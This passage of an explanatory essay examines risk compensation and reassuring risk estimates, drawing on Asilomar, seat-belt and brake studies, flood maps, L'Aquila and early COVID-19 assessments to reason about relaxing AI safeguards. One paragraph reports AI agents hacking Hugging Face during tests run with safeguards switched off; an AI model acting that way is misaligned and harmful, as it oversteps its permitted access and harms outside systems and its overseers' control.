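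The precautions had held back research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and slow the fight against cancer. In 1978, researchers could not put fruit-fly genes into yeast, only because the NIH had not yet decided how they should do it. Some of the precautions also kept scientists from learning. In Fredrickson's account, the experiments that the Asilomar scientists considered too dangerous were the ones that would eventually have to provide the answers.

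### A test for complacency

These calculations and cases suggest four questions to ask when someone relaxes a precaution because an estimate has fallen:

1. Was there new evidence? Without any, the danger may only have come to feel smaller.
2. Does the evidence still apply once the precaution is gone? If it doesn't, relying on it is the conditional-estimate error.
3. Can people reverse the step? If they can't, and more information is on its way, they may do better to wait.
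4. Would the opposite result have led them to tighten precautions? If not, the evidence probably did not drive the decision.

A "no" to any of the four questions does not prove complacency. People may have to take an irreversible step because waiting would be worse. They may also drop a precaution because it has become expensive or proved useless, even though the estimated risk has not changed. Four "yes" answers do not show that the remaining risk is worth taking, because that also depends on what the precautions cost and how large the loss could be.

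The lower estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 clearly justified fewer precautions. It was based on new telescope observations, and it did not depend on a precaution, since nobody had tried to deflect the asteroid. When the chance of impact fell below 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) withdrew its warning but continued to track the asteroid, which it expected to see again in 2028, four years before the possible impact. IAWN's rules also require it to issue a warning when the chance of impact rises above 1% for any asteroid wider than about 10 metres.

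Recombinant DNA is a contested case. The historian Susan Wright devotes a chapter of *Molecular Politics* to "the politics of risk assessment", and puts the words "new evidence" in quotation marks in one of its headings. Some of the evidence does fail the second question, because researchers carried out many of the 250 harmless studies under the containment rules, and those studies can't show what would have happened without the rules. The finding that K-12 does not settle in the human gut is much better evidence, because it would still hold if a bacterium escaped, but it doesn't apply to other organisms that researchers might want to modify.

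Easing the rules was only partly reversible, because the NIH could tighten them again but nobody could have recalled a bacterium that had spread. It is harder to judge whether a worrying result would have led to stricter rules. The scientists had called for a pause in 1974 without proof of danger, which suggests that they would have responded to evidence of it. But they also wanted to get on with their research, and in his draft Berg used the reassuring findings to argue against any special legislation. The evidence justified easing the rules for K-12, but it was weaker support for doing without a law, which could have covered other organisms and private companies outside the NIH's control.

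The second question also applies to a reassurance about AI. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, in commercially released models "subject to reasonable safeguards". If that is right, it justifies confidence in models with those safeguards, but it doesn't justify removing them. The essay notes that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during tests in which the company had deliberately switched off its standard commercial safeguards, and reasonably objects to treating the incident as typical of products on sale. But the incident is more relevant than the products' good record to anyone thinking of relaxing the safeguards, because it shows what similar models did without them.

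## How people behave when they feel protected

Most research on how people respond when a danger seems to shrink is about measures that actually protect them, such as seat belts, brakes and vaccines.

### Peltzman and the price of fast driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, penetration-resistant windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked whether these features had saved lives.

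In his model, drivers want to stay alive, but they also want what he called driving intensity, such as speed and thrills. More intensity raises their chance of dying. A safer car makes that increase smaller, and people usually do more of something they enjoy when it becomes less risky.

A hypothetical driver values his life at $10 million. On an ordinary trip, he has a 4 in 10 million chance of dying. Driving faster would save him five minutes, which he values at $1.50, but would add 2 in 10 million to the risk. That added risk costs him $2, so he keeps to the lower speed. A seat belt then halves both risks. Speeding now costs him only $1, so he speeds, and his total risk is 3 in 10 million. He is safer than he was without the belt, but he has given up half the belt's safety benefit for a quicker trip. The model does not determine the size of the effect, which Peltzman acknowledged could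 be trivial or substantial.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to test whether car safety rules had reduced road deaths. He estimated how deaths had depended on factors such as alcohol, income, speed and the number of young drivers before the rules, then projected how many there would have been without them. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

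Peltzman's conclusion depends on the projection, and its critics reported errors in his data and found that his model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

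Other economists found a smaller offset, or none. Robert Crandall and John Graham extended the data to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset, but later found one in studies of seat belts. The answer therefore seems to depend heavily on the data and the method. According to *Unintended Consequences*, an article from Peltzman's business school, Chicago Booth, he accepted criticisms of how he had used his data. The article concludes that belts saved lives, although riskier driving cancelled part of the benefit.

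### Calculating the offset

Suppose a device would halve deaths per mile if everyone drove as before, but drivers respond by taking risks that raise deaths per mile by 20%. For every 100 deaths before the device, there are now

100 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 60.

If a safety device alone would cut deaths by 50%, but riskier behaviour raises them by 20%, deaths fall by 40%. The offset is the share of the safety gain that people lose by being less careful, here 10/50, or 20%. In general, if the device alone cuts deaths by a fraction *e* and riskier behaviour raises them by a fraction *b*, the remaining share of deaths is (1 − *e*)(1 + *b*).

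The same change in behaviour matters much more when the protection is weak.

| Cut in deaths from the device alone | Change in deaths if risk-taking adds 20% |
|---|---|
| 50% | −40% |
| 20% | −4% |
| 10% | +8% |
| None | +20% |

Drivers would have to double the risk they take to cancel out the benefit of a device that halves deaths, but increase it by only about 11% if the device cuts deaths by 10%. The last row applies to pedestrians, who get no protection from the driver's seat belt but are exposed to more danger when the driver speeds up. A rule can therefore save lives overall while making some people less safe.

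### Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, went further and proposed that people have a target level of risk, which they compare with the risk they feel they are running. If they feel safer than the target, they take more risks until the two match. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares this to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room is colder than its setting. If he is right, people's extra risk-taking would eventually offset 100% of a safety device's benefit, unless something changed their target.

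Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. Drivers apparently took more care while the roads felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to them. But Sweden also lowered speed limits for the changeover, which would have prevented some accidents regardless of how drivers felt.

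Most traffic researchers accept that people compensate for safety measures to some degree, but they reject risk homeostasis, the theory that people always compensate fully. William Evans and John Graham studied seat-belt laws in the 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that the laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. That was roughly what engineers had predicted, so they rejected risk homeostasis. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams, two safety researchers, compared belief in the theory to belief in a flat Earth. Road deaths per American fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard to explain if people always return to the same level of risk.

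Wilde could reply that the target level of risk had fallen. His theory allows for that, and he recommended lowering the target by rewarding people for avoiding accidents. His article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, describes two American mines that offered such rewards. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and about 2% at the other, and the effect lasted for more than a decade.

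These results are impressive, but workers who lose a bonus when they report an injury have a reason not to report it. Most theories of behaviour would also predict that rewards for safety make people safer. A more serious problem is that Wilde did not explain how to measure the target level of risk. Without a separate measurement, a supporter can attribute unchanged deaths to an unchanged target and fewer deaths to a lower one, so neither result could count against the theory.

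### Anti-lock brakes, airbags and seat belts

The clearest evidence that people can offset much of a safety measure's benefit by taking more risks comes from a several-year study of taxis in Munich. One company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The cars were otherwise identical. Taxis with the new brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, although the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. If the brakes would have prevented accidents had people driven as before, the change in driving cancelled the whole benefit.

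Taxi drivers in Oslo whose cars had anti-lock brakes also followed the car in front more closely, leaving an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 for drivers without them. At 80 kilometres an hour, the difference is about 13 metres.

However, some accidents that look like risk compensation have another cause. Leonard Evans and Peter Gerrish found that on wet roads, American cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. That increase could happen even if drivers with anti-lock brakes were no more reckless, because a car that stops quickly is harder for the driver behind to avoid.

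*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with airbags. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags or anti-lock brakes, which should have made the devices look effective. But neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to drive faster.

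That is a lot to conclude from their data. Only 16 of the accidents caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%, or about three such accidents even if every car had an airbag. The researchers also had no measurements of speed. Airbags do not prevent collisions, so we would expect the collision rate to stay the same if drivers with airbags had not changed their behaviour. The result for anti-lock brakes is better evidence of an offset, but drivers may also have used the brakes incorrectly.

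Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found no significant support for the theory that people drive less carefully with belts on. The laws were associated with 4–6% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024) replicated this result in *Mandatory seatbelt laws and traffic fatalities*. With 22 more years of data, they estimated a reduction of 5–9% for laws that let the police stop a car solely because someone inside is not wearing a belt.

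These reductions look small next to the 40–60% cut in the risk of death that crash studies typically find for belts. Part of the gap arises because a law affects only the people who start wearing belts in response to it, so the whole gap can't be treated as an offset from riskier driving. Suppose belts halve the risk of death, and a law raises their use from 50% to 70%. Deaths should then fall by about 13%, even if nobody drives differently. They will fall by less if the most dangerous drivers ignore the law.

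In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) nevertheless argue that the gap shows how much crash studies exaggerate the benefit of seat belts, though they acknowledge that the two types of study measure different things. Their strongest point is that crash studies leave out everyone who did not crash, so they can't show whether belts made crashes more or less common.

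Direct observation of drivers has produced mixed results. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers measured speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. But in a Dutch experiment, people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when the researcher made them wear one. A follow-up found that new belt wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. Evidence about pedestrians is mixed too. After Britain's 1983 seat-belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, the statisticians who reported this, warned that something other than the law might explain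 the increases.

### HIV pills and the HPV vaccine

Doctors have had similar worries about protecting people from sexually transmitted infections. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that prevents HIV infection, and critics feared that people who took it would stop using condoms. PROUD, an English trial published in 2016, gave about half of 544 gay and bisexual men PrEP immediately and the rest a year later. The men knew which group they were in, so they could adjust their behaviour.

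HIV infections were 86% lower in the group that took PrEP immediately. That figure already includes the effect of any riskier behaviour, so such behaviour offset at most a small part of the protection. Some men on PrEP did seem to take more risks, as more of them reported sex without condoms with ten or more partners. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in the two groups. But a 2018 review of 17 studies by Michael Traeger and colleagues found that condom use mostly fell among men taking PrEP, and that rectal chlamydia, which the pills do not prevent, became more common. PrEP, like seat belts, may protect people against one harm while increasing their exposure to another.

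Some parents feared that vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, would encourage them to have sex. Robert Bednarczyk and colleagues checked the medical records of 1,398 girls in Atlanta for up to three years after the age at which doctors recommend the vaccine. Vaccinated girls were not significantly more likely to become pregnant, to need a test for a sexually transmitted infection or to get advice about contraception. The study was too small to rule out a modest increase. Parents had also chosen whether to vaccinate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

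### When people compensate

Why would taxi drivers use up the benefit of better brakes while vaccinated girls seem to behave much as before? In a lecture in 2000, the traffic-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely:

1. People notice the safety measure.
2. It affects them, for example by making them feel safer or a task easier.
3. They have a motive to change their behaviour.
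4. They have enough control over their behaviour to change it.

Anti-lock brakes meet all four conditions for a taxi driver. He feels them working whenever he brakes hard, they make his job easier, he earns more by driving faster, and nobody in the car enforces the speed limit. An airbag, by contrast, stays out of sight until a crash. Vrolix cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that only make injuries less severe. An 11-year-old who gets the HPV vaccine may hardly think about it again, and may not want to do anything it would make safer. PrEP users take a pill regularly and often have a reason to stop using condoms, so the conditions correctly predict more compensation among them.

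The conditions are a checklist, and can't be used to work out how strong a motive has to be or how large the offset will be when a measure meets only two or three of them.

### Insurance and careless driving

Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because others bear some of the cost of a crash, even though insurance makes the crash no less likely or painful. Insured people may also make more claims without having more accidents, so researchers studying carelessness have to measure accidents or injuries rather than claims.

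In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied road deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998. During this period, some states adopted no-fault insurance laws, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and victims have less freedom to sue. Careless drivers therefore pay less for the harm they do to others. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that these laws increased deaths by about 10%.

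The result is disputed. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND, an American research institute, had compared accident rates in states with and without no-fault insurance and found no significant effect. But if Cohen and Dehejia are right, drivers became more careless even though nobody had told them the roads were safer.

### From protection to forecasts

A forecast belongs in the last row of the offset table, because it protects nobody. If people respond to a reassuring forecast by taking 20% more risk, the risk rises by the full 20%, because no safety gain offsets it. The most encouraging finding from road safety research, that people usually keep much of the safety they gain, therefore does not apply to forecasts. Taking more risk can still be reasonable if people previously overestimated the danger.

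The psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg's theory fits forecasts better than Peltzman's model. Klebelsberg distinguished between how safe people are and how safe they feel. He argued that a measure makes people safer if it improves their actual safety more than their feeling of safety, and endangers them if it does the opposite. A reassuring forecast can improve only the feeling. The Swedish drivers offer some support for this theory, since they became more careful without any new device in their cars. But driving on an unfamiliar side of the road may also have changed their actual danger, and they were responding to what they saw around them rather than to a published number.

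A forecast is also less likely than a set of brakes to meet Hedlund's first two conditions. Many people who make decisions about AI may never see a given forecast, and those who see one get no feedback from it as they work. The other two may well hold, because a developer that wants to release a product before its competitors has a motive to relax its precautions and, unless a law forbids it, the freedom to do so. Hedlund was writing about injuries, though, and his conditions have not been tested on published forecasts.

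Driver-assistance systems offer a closer parallel for reassurances about a safeguard, such as an AI developer's filters. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but early systems could not detect stationary vehicles. In a 1995 simulator study, drivers who used it reacted too late and hit a stationary queue more often than drivers without it, even though the researcher had told them about its limits. In another study, four of 12 drivers crashed into the car in front when the system failed. Customers might therefore rely too heavily on a developer's filters even if the documentation includes a warning.

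### From drivers to companies

Nearly all of these measurements concern individuals. The Munich taxis belonged to a company, but the study measured how its drivers behaved, not whether its managers spent less on training once the cars had better brakes. Companies could be slower to compensate, because a driver can speed up without asking anyone, while a company that wants to cut its safety tests may need several people to agree. But once managers approve a cut, it applies to every product they release, while a reckless taxi driver affects only his own car.

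Moral hazard may also be stronger in companies than among drivers. A speeding driver risks his own life as well as other people's, which limits the danger he will accept, so a study of drivers could underestimate how much risk a manager who cancels safety tests would take. But a company can change its employees' motives, as the two mines did when they paid workers for avoiding accidents. An AI developer could similarly reward staff for finding faults before a release, as long as the bonus did not also encourage them to hide the faults they missed.

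## What people do when told that a risk is low

A medical test result, like a forecast, gives people information about a danger without changing it. If a smoker puts off quitting after learning that she lacks a gene linked to lung cancer, the news must be the reason for the delay.

### Genetic test results

Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined 18 trials in which researchers told some adults their genetic risk of a disease that healthier behaviour could make less likely, such as lung cancer or type 2 diabetes. The comparison groups received no risk estimate, or one based on other information, such as family history.

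The genetic results made little difference to people's behavior. In six trials with 2,663 smokers, the odds of quitting were 0.92 times as high among those who received their results as among those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35). Seven trials with 1,784 people found a slight improvement in diet, of 0.12 standard deviations, and six trials with 1,704 people found almost no change in physical activity. None of these effects was statistically significant, although the one on diet came close.

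Those totals combine people who learned that they had a risky gene variant with people who learned that they did not, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out. Hollands and colleagues therefore compared the two groups. In five trials, the odds of quitting smoking were 1.26 times as high among people told that they had the variant. If 20% of smokers quit after learning that they did not have it, about 24% would quit after learning that they did, with a confidence interval from 17% to 33%.

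Only one of six such comparisons was statistically significant. In a trial of people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, those who learned that they carried a risky variant were more likely to take medicines or vitamins to try to prevent the disease. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in six independent comparisons about a quarter of the time.

Even a real difference between people who got good news and people who got bad news could arise because the bad news made people more careful, rather than because the good news made them careless. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who got good news with similar people who got no news. The trials were also weak, as Hollands and colleagues judged only four of the 18 to have a low risk of bias, and most relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. Given these results, a large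 effect on habits is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### A clear screening result

About nine in ten people screened for bowel cancer get a clear result, according to a poster by Knudsen, Hjartåker and colleagues (2016) for *The 11th Nordic Nutrition Conference*. They describe the worry that a clear result may give people less reason to live healthily. If it does, a screening programme that catches cancer early in a few people could make many others less healthy.

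Trials of general health checks offer little sign that reassurance makes people less careful. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of general health checks in adults*, a review of such trials, found that checks did not reduce smoking or drinking in seven of the eight randomised trials that measured either. In one of the seven, with 1,104 Danish adults, the odds of daily smoking a year later were 0.99 times as high in the group offered checks, and the odds of binge drinking were 0.82 times as high, but neither difference was statistically significant. If reassuring results had led many people to smoke more, smoking should have risen in the group offered checks, unless people with bad results cut down enough to hide the increase.

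Diet and exercise often improved after health checks. In a Minnesota project with 847 participants, the screened group burned about 3,100 kilocalories a week through physical activity, compared with 2,400 in the control group. But the project also taught people about healthy living, so the difference may not be due to the test results.

Self-reports are less of a problem in *Effect of screening for Type 2 diabetes on population-level self-rated health outcomes*, which followed patients of one general practice for 13 years after the practice began screening for diabetes. The screened and unscreened groups had similar amounts of heart disease and similar results on most clinical measures. If reassuring results had led people to neglect their health for years, we might expect the screened group to have done worse.

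Good news seems to change what some people believe. *Neutral, Negative, or Negligible?* reports that some patients lowered their estimates of their own risk after genomic screening found nothing. The researchers blamed the results letter, which had not explained the test's limits well enough. They also cite a study of people at high risk of diabetes, in which those who screened negative had much the same intentions to change their behaviour as a control group. In research on men who have sex with men, some continued to practise safe sex after several negative HIV tests, while others took more risks.

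People who get a reassuring test result may keep up their precautions because they think the precautions worked. *Patient accounts of diagnostic testing for familial hypercholesterolaemia* reports interviews with people tested for an inherited condition that causes high cholesterol. Some who got the all-clear took it as proof that their diet and exercise were working and planned to continue, which is the reverse of the conditional-estimate error. One said, "it shows that I am looking after myself". However, a patient with bad habits could take the same result as proof that those habits were harmless.

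### When people come to feel more at risk

Far more experiments have tried to alarm people than to reassure them. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) combined experiments that had succeeded in making people more worried about a risk, or in making it seem more likely or more serious. People's intentions to take precautions rose by 0.31 standard deviations (217 comparisons), and the precautions they took rose by 0.23 (93 comparisons). An effect of 0.23 means that the average person in the alarmed group took more precautions than about 59% of the control group.

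The effects were larger when the experimenters also persuaded people that a precaution worked and that they could take it. Intentions then rose by 0.98 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.45, so someone who measured only intentions would have overestimated the change in behaviour by a factor of about two.

Sheeran and colleagues left out messages that failed to raise people's sense of risk. Their averages therefore measure what happens once people believe a warning, but not how often people believe one, and they overstate what a typical warning achieves.

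If reassurance has the opposite effect to alarm, people who believe a message that a risk is low should become slightly less careful. The two effects may differ in size, though. Stopping a precaution usually takes less effort than starting one, which would make reassurance more powerful than alarm. But people who already take a precaution may keep it up from habit. The meta-analysis can't settle this, because all of its experiments raised people's sense of risk.

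### Homes that leave the flood zone

American flood maps provide evidence of how people respond when their homes are reclassified as higher or lower risk. The federal government maps the areas where it estimates that the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. When it updates a map, it adds some homes to this high-risk zone and removes others.

Mulder (2021), in *Mismeasuring Risk*, studied homes that moved into the flood zone. Insurance costs more there, but the federal flood insurance programme kept premiums for these homes fixed for two years, so Mulder could separate the effect of the new classification from the effect of a higher price. Over those two years, the share of these homes with flood insurance more than doubled compared with homes in the same postcodes that stayed outside the zone.

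*Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) uses 15 years of flood map updates and records of 60 million insurance policies. The updates moved about 1 million properties into the high-risk zone and more than 2.4 million out of it. Neighbourhoods got their new maps in different years, so Weill could compare those that already had them with those that did not. For every five properties that left the zone, one household dropped its flood insurance. Nationally, the updates reduced the number of policies by about 100,000.

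Price can't explain why people dropped their flood insurance, because insurance is cheaper outside the flood zone. A legal rule explains part of the drop. Owners with a federally backed mortgage must insure a home inside the zone, so some whose homes were removed from it may have dropped a policy they had never wanted. Weill could not fully separate this effect from a change in beliefs, but found evidence that beliefs mattered too. When homes were added to the zone, some of their neighbours just outside it also bought insurance, although the rule did not apply to them.

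Much of the reassurance was wrong. The new maps left out about 5 million properties that belonged in the high-risk zone according to an independent flood model, partly because the official maps ignore flooding caused directly by heavy rain. Even a correct map can mislead people who live near the zone's boundary. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year is inside the zone and has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. A home with a 0.9% yearly chance is outside the zone, but its 30-year chance is still 24%.

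Dropping flood insurance leaves owners worse off after a flood but does not make their houses more likely to flood. Still, unlike most of the evidence from medical tests, these figures show what people actually did. Dropping insurance also meets two of the conditions that Hedlund proposed for risk compensation, because owners save money by cancelling a policy and are free to do so once the legal rule no longer applies.

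### News of a possible remedy for climate change

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Some critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions. Nobody has yet deployed it on a large scale, so experiments on this concern test how people respond to hearing about it rather than to being protected by it.

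Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that a highly optimistic description of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, among conservatives and others alike. The description suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change. A more moderate description had no such effect.

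Later studies that used balanced descriptions mostly found no effect. In March 2022, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo gave 2,284 Americans short texts on several topics, without revealing that the study was only about climate change (*Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, 2024). One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third read nothing about the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or another charity.

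| Outcome | Read about geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read nothing on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect on any of the outcomes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that the text changed the share of people giving to the climate charity by less than 5 percentage points. But only about 15% of people gave, so a drop of 4 points would have gone undetected and would still have meant losing more than a quarter of the donors.

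In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner (2023) showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group and counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Advertisements that presented geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy did not get a clearly different response from those that presented clean technology that way. The large sample makes the result more precise, but liking a page takes very little effort.

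Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, surveyed 2,509 Americans and found that reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on support for eight climate policies. This may be because the information worried people. Those who read it became less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions (by 0.14 standard deviations) and more inclined to think that failing to cut emissions now would force people to use unproven and harmful technologies later (by 0.20 standard deviations). The results are therefore weak evidence of what people do when they believe a reassuring message, because most participants probably did not find this one reassuring.

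Some experiments have even found that hearing about geoengineering makes people more willing to act. In one, Germans who read about it became more willing to pay to offset carbon emissions.

On a geoengineering mailing list, Olaf Corry objected to the conclusion in Antoan and colleagues' paper that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. He argued that governments and companies could use the prospect of geoengineering to justify weaker climate policies whatever the public thinks. Another member, Douglas MacMartin, agreed that opinion surveys do not reliably predict policy, but doubted that geoengineering would lead people to conclude that they no longer needed to cut emissions.

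A trial now under way tests something closer to a reassuring forecast. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, planned to recruit 10,000 Americans. Some would read scientists' projections of climate damage, and others would also read forecasts of economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that the growth forecasts would reduce support for drastic measures, such as bans on fossil fuels, but not for mild ones, such as product labels. They also planned to give participants a real choice between keeping a cash bonus and using it to reduce emissions. The trial is registered to end in January 2027, and its registry entry lists no results.

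### L'Aquila

The best-known case of people apparently dying because officials reassured them comes from L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. Small earthquakes shook the area for months in early 2009, and a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by predicting a large one. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought scientists to the city to assess the danger.

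In a television interview before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. Seismologists reject this reasoning, since small shocks release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake and slightly raise the chance of one. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

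Late on 5 April, another shock hit the city, and at 3.32 the next morning a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some families traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but relatives later testified that some of the victims had stayed inside that night because of what officials had said.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later. The courts accepted that an official's reassurance had contributed to some of the deaths, but did not hold the scientists criminally responsible for it.

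That finding rests largely on what bereaved relatives remembered. They may well have been right about why their families stayed indoors, but nobody counted how many people slept outside before and after the interview. We therefore can't say how many residents stayed indoors because of the interview, or how many would have done so anyway.

The true risk that night was probably low, but spending the night in the car was only a small inconvenience. Suppose the chance of a major earthquake was 1 in 1,000. The one that struck killed about 1 in 230 residents, so each resident's chance of dying would have been about 4 in a million. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth about $44. People in fragile old houses had more to gain, and many of them might reasonably have gone outside even if De Bernardinis had given them an accurate estimate.

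### When reassurance changes behaviour

People took fewer precautions when the message implied that a particular precaution was no longer needed. The flood maps took homes out of the zone where many owners had to buy insurance. De Bernardinis told residents who were wondering whether to sleep outside that they could relax. The optimistic text in Raimi and colleagues' experiment suggested that little more would have to be done about emissions. By contrast, a reassuring genetic test result removes only one of many reasons to give up smoking, and balanced descriptions of geoengineering don't suggest that anyone can stop cutting emissions.

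This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it directly, and the cases differ in other ways. Cancelling a policy or staying in bed is a single decision that immediately saves money or trouble, whereas smoking and diet are habits that people find hard to change in either direction. The flood maps and De Bernardinis also had official authority.

It is also unclear how often reassurance that weakens people's intentions also changes their behaviour. Raimi and colleagues measured only stated support, Weill measured only insurance purchases, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found no significant change in either intentions or behaviour. The trials of alarming messages suggest that behaviour changes less than intentions do, but reassured people may find it easier to act on their intentions, because they only have to stop taking precautions.

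On this evidence, a figure such as 0.38% is unlikely to change much by itself, because people cannot tell from it which precaution to drop. A statement that a particular AI system is safe enough to release without further tests would be more like the flood maps.

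## Reassuring official assessments early in the COVID-19 pandemic

In January and February 2020, health agencies in the United States and Europe repeatedly told the public that the risk from a new coronavirus was low. By the end of March, many of the same people were under orders to stay at home. This episode offers more evidence about governments than L'Aquila does, because a British public inquiry has since questioned the ministers and advisers who had to act on the early assessments.

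### What the agencies said

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a running summary of the outbreak. Shortly after 10 January, when nobody had reported a case outside China, the CDC (2020) considered the risk to the American public low "at this time". Later that month, it limited this assessment to the "immediate health risk" and warned that cases might appear in the United States. After they did, the CDC called the virus "a very serious public health threat" but still considered the immediate risk low.

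At a press conference on 28 January, the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, again described that risk as low. According to Roll Call's *Coronavirus transmission* (2020), all four officials there stressed that little was known about the virus, but felt that Americans had no reason to worry. By 20 February, the CDC's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Summary* reported that the virus met two of the criteria for a pandemic. It still described the immediate risk as low for the general public, "who are unlikely to be exposed". A later version said that a pandemic was likely, and repeated that the immediate risk to most Americans was low.

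The CDC took precautions even while it considered the risk low. It activated its emergency response system on 21 January and raised its travel alert two days later. The CDC's *2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Key Points* (2020) describes a strategy of alerting travellers, isolating infected people and tracing their contacts. At the end of January, the government barred entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. The most damaging delay was in testing. The kits that the CDC sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty, and regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. A belief that the risk was low does not explain the faulty kits, but the shortage of tests meant that the CDC was judging how many people were exposed without being able to look for most of them.

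The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which advises governments in the European Union (EU), was more explicit about its assumptions. On 17 January, its *Cluster of pneumonia cases caused by a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China, 2020* (2020) rated the likelihood of a case reaching the EU as low, but did not exclude it. Five days later, the ECDC expected further global spread. On 31 January, it rated the likelihood of further limited spread within Europe as "very low to low", provided that countries detected cases early and controlled infection properly. In another January assessment, it said the risk of spread in the community would be very high if a country detected a case late and did not control infection properly.

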